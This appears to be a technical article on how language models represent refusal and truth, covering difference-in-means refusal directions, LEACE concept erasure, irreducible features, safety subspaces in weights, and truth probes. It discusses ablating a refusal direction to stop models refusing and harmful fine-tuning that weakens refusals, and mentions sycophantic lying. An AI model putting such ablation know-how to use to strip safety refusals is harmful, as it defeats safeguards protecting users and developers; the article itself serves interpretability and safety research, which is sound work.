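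The participation ratio describes everything that varies in the activations, including subject and style, so it is the least informative count for refusal. The number of dimensions also depends on how one measures dimension. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, uses an estimate called intrinsic dimension, computed from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because they vary equally along two axes, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone gives each point's position.

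### The ceiling set by the labels

Difference-in-means on two groups of prompts gives one vector at each layer and token, however complicated the model's representation is. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about erasing a label from activations so that linear probes can no longer predict it.

A linear probe trained to minimise a convex error measure, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation, so replacing every activation with its group's average can't increase the probe's error. If all the averages are equal, the probe then gives the same output for every example, which is a constant guess.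 So its error on the real activations can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

Erasing a label so that linear probes cannot predict it requires making the class averages equal. Two averages differ along one line, so removing one direction is enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that LEACE removes at most one direction for a label with two classes. With k classes, k − 1 vectors lead from one average to all the others, so erasure takes at most k − 1 directions.

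Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, by removing 17 dimensions at a layer. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions, yet probes could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. The number of dimensions a method removes is therefore a poor measure of how many a concept occupies.

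The same reasoning applies to harmfulness and refusal. Suppose that the average activations for four groups of requests are as follows.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Harmful request | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |

The usual comparison is between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The average activations of the two groups differ by (2, 2, 1), and dividing this difference by its length, 3, gives the refusal direction, (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). Ablating that direction moves both averages to (0, 0, 0), and a linear probe can no longer tell the two groups apart.

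The same ablation leaves the other two cells distinct. The average for harmful requests that the model answers becomes (1.11, −0.89, −0.44), and the average for harmless requests that it refuses becomes (−0.89, 1.11, −0.44). To make all four averages coincide, an experimenter has to remove three directions, because the vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 1) don't lie in one plane. If the last average were (2, 2, 0), removing two would be enough. The 1 in (2, 2, 1) is an interaction, an effect that appears only when a request is harmful and the model also refuses it.

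Comparing two cells of the two-by-two design can yield only one direction, while comparing all four can yield up to three. Joad and colleagues' 11 categories of refusal can yield up to 11. Using more groups raises this maximum, but the model may not have more directions to find.

To find several directions from only harmful and harmless prompts, researchers had to use more than each group's average activations, such as the difference between the two prompts in a single pair or how a direction affects the model's replies.

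### Why the 2024 result was not a foregone conclusion

Directional ablation of a difference-in-means vector makes the two groups' averages equal at the layer and token where the vector was computed. Belrose and colleagues point out that this operation, which earlier work calls mean projection, always meets their condition for hiding a group difference from linear probes. Arditi and colleagues' ablation therefore had to hide the difference between their harmful and harmless training prompts from linear probes at that layer and token. Their method could also return only one direction from each layer and token.

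Ablating the vector was not guaranteed to stop the models from refusing, because the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and can respond to differences that remain when the averages are equal. Suppose that three harmful requests have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, while three harmless ones all have the value 0. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that measures of how well a probe ranks examples can still detect a difference when the averages are equal. The ablated vector also comes from one layer, and the averages at other layers may differ along other directions.

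Other experiments show that making a label undetectable to probes can have little effect on behaviour. Erasing part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's layers before the eighth changed its word predictions only mildly. Ablating one of Joad and colleagues' single-category directions should also hide that category from linear probes at the point where the direction was measured, yet it typically suppressed very few refusals in Gemma. The labels explain why Arditi and colleagues found one vector at a time, but not why that vector controlled refusal in each of their models, which is therefore a substantial result about how those models behave.

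The strength of the result may depend on how the directions are removed. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B using two methods that remove the same number of directions. LEACE accounts for correlations between features so that it changes the activations as little as possible, while the other method, an orthogonal projection, ignores these correlations. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal projection, while removing random directions had no effect. They conclude that the orthogonal method alone would have made them overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

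Directional ablation is also an orthogonal projection, so it may overstate how much refusal depends on the direction it removes. The ablated chat models kept most of their scores on general benchmarks, which suggests that ablation did little other damage. Repeating the 2024 experiment with LEACE would test this better.

### Bundles of directions and irreducible features

Suppose an experimenter has enough labels and finds that refusal occupies three dimensions. These might be three separate one-dimensional features, or one feature that needs all three. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates the two cases. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

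- The parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some inputs vary along only one of the parts and the rest lie elsewhere. Their example is a representation of dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in this way is irreducible. The circle on which language models represent the days of the week is close to irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent.

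Real activations rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. One measure is the smallest amount of information that two parts share under any rotation. The other, the mixture index, is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow straight band. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters on these two measures. The clusters that form circles for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28.

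The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" while moving the activation to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did.

Engels and colleagues did not study refusal, but their definition can be applied to it. Suppose that 45% of requests are harmless and answered, 45% are harmful and refused, 5% are harmless but refused, and 5% are harmful but answered. If harmfulness and refusal each have an axis with values of 0 or 1, a straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) contains 90% of the requests. The days of the week are seven points on a circle, and no straight line can pass through more than two of them, or 29%. Harmfulness and refusal would therefore be much closer to a mixture than the days of the week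 are.

The reasons for refusing probably form a mixture too, like breeds of dog, because a refused request is usually harmful, unclear or impossible to answer, and seldom all three. The definition doesn't apply to refusal cones, which describe interventions rather than features.

On this evidence, refusal looks more like several one-dimensional features than a single irreducible multidimensional one, but nobody seems to have tested it for irreducibility. A finding that refusal is irreducible would also need support from an intervention. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, so a feature could be irreducible in the activations without the model using it as a unit.

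### Safety subspaces in the weights

Researchers have also asked whether safety training changes a model's weights in a few distinctive directions. If it did, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning, which can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

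Ponkshe and colleagues took the difference between the weights of each base model and its chat version, and split it into orthogonal directions ordered by size. They then fine-tuned the chat model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the largest directions. These directions held no larger a share of the weight change from harmful training than from mathematics training. Keeping them preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the increase in harmfulness, than keeping the same number of random directions. The researchers conclude that these directions make training more effective, whatever its purpose.

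The evidence for that last claim is weaker for harmfulness than the conclusion suggests. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. When the researchers kept the largest three quarters of the directions, the harmful version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 when they chose the same share in two random ways. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the largest directions scored 1.90 and the random choices scored 1.92 and 1.83, so the largest directions had no clear advantage.

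A second experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and then removed the largest directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly. The harmful examples had limited effects, which made a selective improvement hard to detect. In Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, they raised the harmfulness score only from 1.30 to 1.96.

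Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. They reasoned that if a safety subspace existed, safety training and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite ways. In the chat models, however, the overlap was greatest between harmful training and mathematics training. This is a problem for defences that filter weight changes by their largest directions. But the method ranks directions by how much the weights changed along them, so it could miss a direction along which a small change has a large effect on refusal.

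Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment, on activations, seems to contradict the work on refusal directions. They compared the subspaces that contain most of the activations' total size for mathematics prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace, so the researchers found no evidence of a distinct safety subspace in activations either.

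Two groups can overlap almost completely on this measure and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmless prompts give activations near (10, 1) and harmful ones near (10, −1). The main directions of the two groups have a cosine of 0.98, and the overlap measure, which squares the cosine, is 0.96. Yet the sign of the second entry separates the groups perfectly. Overlapping subspaces are therefore compatible with a linear harmfulness direction, like those Llorente-Saguer found in 12 models. They are also consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo-3's activations vary unusually little along its refusal direction.

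### How the count changed for truthfulness

Research on how models represent truth has developed much like research on refusal, starting from a single direction. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

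Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with a second direction. They describe the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

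For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 1), and measure activations from the topic average. True affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them uses the direction (1, 1). But true negated statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1), and both have a projection of zero onto that direction. The probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, although t_G separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

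In Llama 3 8B, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher along t_G than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional subspace in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The number of dimensions stayed at two when they added German statements and statements joined by "and" or "or".

The number of labelled groups limits how many directions a comparison can find, which helps explain why the count here is two. Crossing true and false with affirmative and negated gives four groups, which allow up to three directions. One is polarity itself, which the equation absorbs into the topic averages. The other two are truth and its interaction with polarity. A design that crosses truth with another variable could reveal more directions, just as crossing harmfulness with refusal allows more than the usual comparison.

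Probes with more than two classes can also find more than one dimension. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and found that they were not exact opposites, so they spanned two dimensions. That count alone is not very informative, because any two vectors that don't lie on one line span two dimensions. The more useful result is that the probe that generalised better gave directions further from being opposites.

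Recent work on truth directions suggests that the count also depends on the task, the layer and the instructions given to the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, still treats it as an open question how much of the representation fits on one direction.

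Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well between these kinds but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data worked on all of it. So probes can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists, because training on one kind of example may not find it.

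Ying and colleagues then removed the general probe's direction, trained another probe, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to each other, each separated true from false in every domain. This is consistent with the rule that removing one direction is enough to erase a two-class label, because a direction that separates the classes need not be the one whose removal erases the label. If the averages for false and true statements are (0, 0) and (3, 3), removing (1, 0) leaves a difference along (0, 1) that a second probe can use, while removing (0.71, 0.71) erases the difference in one step.

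Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether two probes will behave alike. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Probes along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are orthogonal, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first axis. Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosines. Most studies of refusal report ordinary cosines, so some refusal directions that look distinct may give nearly the same readings on real prompts.

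Truth and refusal differ most clearly under intervention. Ying and colleagues found that steering their model along domain-specific truth directions made it more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general truth direction slightly worsened its performance. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. In many models, however, a single direction does control refusal of harmful requests.
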